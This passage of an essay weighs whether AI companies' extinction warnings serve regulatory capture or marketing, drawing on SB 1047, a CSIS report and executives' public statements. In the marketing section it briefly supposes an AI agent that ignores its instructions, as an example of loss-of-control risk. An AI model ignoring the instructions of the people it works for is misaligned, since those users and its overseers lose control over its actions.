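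Large companies' resistance to stricter laws is an even better reply. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which was aimed at the largest models. They should have welcomed it if heavy regulation mainly hurt small competitors. Leading the Future's donors are also paying for lighter regulation, the opposite of what this version of the thesis predicts.

But an industry can also capture regulation by making it weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. OpenAI's request for a federal law that overrides state laws but can't block a release fits this pattern, and Zuckerberg's opposition to delays does too. Lawmakers may have had better reasons to copy existing practice, since they knew companies could follow it, but companies were already doing most of what the resulting laws require.

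Critics sometimes call both strict and weak rules regulatory capture, which makes the charge impossible to disprove unless the two are considered separately. The evidence that companies have weakened rules is considerably better than the evidence that they have designed rules to keep small companies out. This suggests that companies aren't exaggerating the risks to get the rules they want, because a company that wants weak rules has little reason to convince lawmakers that its product might kill everyone.

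### The marketing thesis

The marketing thesis concerns customers and investors rather than lawmakers. On this view, warning that AI could destroy the world is also a way to boast about how powerful the product is. The two theses can conflict, because a warning frightening enough to produce a new law might also frighten customers.

The thesis best fits dangers that follow directly from a useful ability, such as hacking or doing office work. It fits loss of control much less well. A bank has little use for an AI agent that might ignore its instructions, so warning about that risk is unlikely to help sell the product.

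If warnings about extinction were good advertising, more technology executives would probably use them. Most have played down the risk instead. Jeff Bezos of Amazon said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped," and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven in 2023. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about the benefits of AI and didn't mention extinction, even though Amazon sells access to Claude and would gain if Claude's frightening reputation attracted customers.

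A defender of the thesis could answer that warnings help only companies that sell themselves as unusually careful. That would explain why Anthropic warns more than Amazon does, but not why Musk warns constantly, since he has published little about making xAI's models safe. It also means the warnings work as advertising only if customers believe Anthropic is more careful, and outside evaluators can now check whether it is.

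Others in the industry seem to think the warnings hurt sales. Amodei wrote in June that people in the industry had begun to describe public fear as a "PR problem" that needed better marketing. He disagreed, arguing that the public was worried because the risks were real. Alongside Zuckerberg's optimistic essay in August, Meta set up a $1 billion fund for US communities near its data centers, hoping to reduce local opposition.
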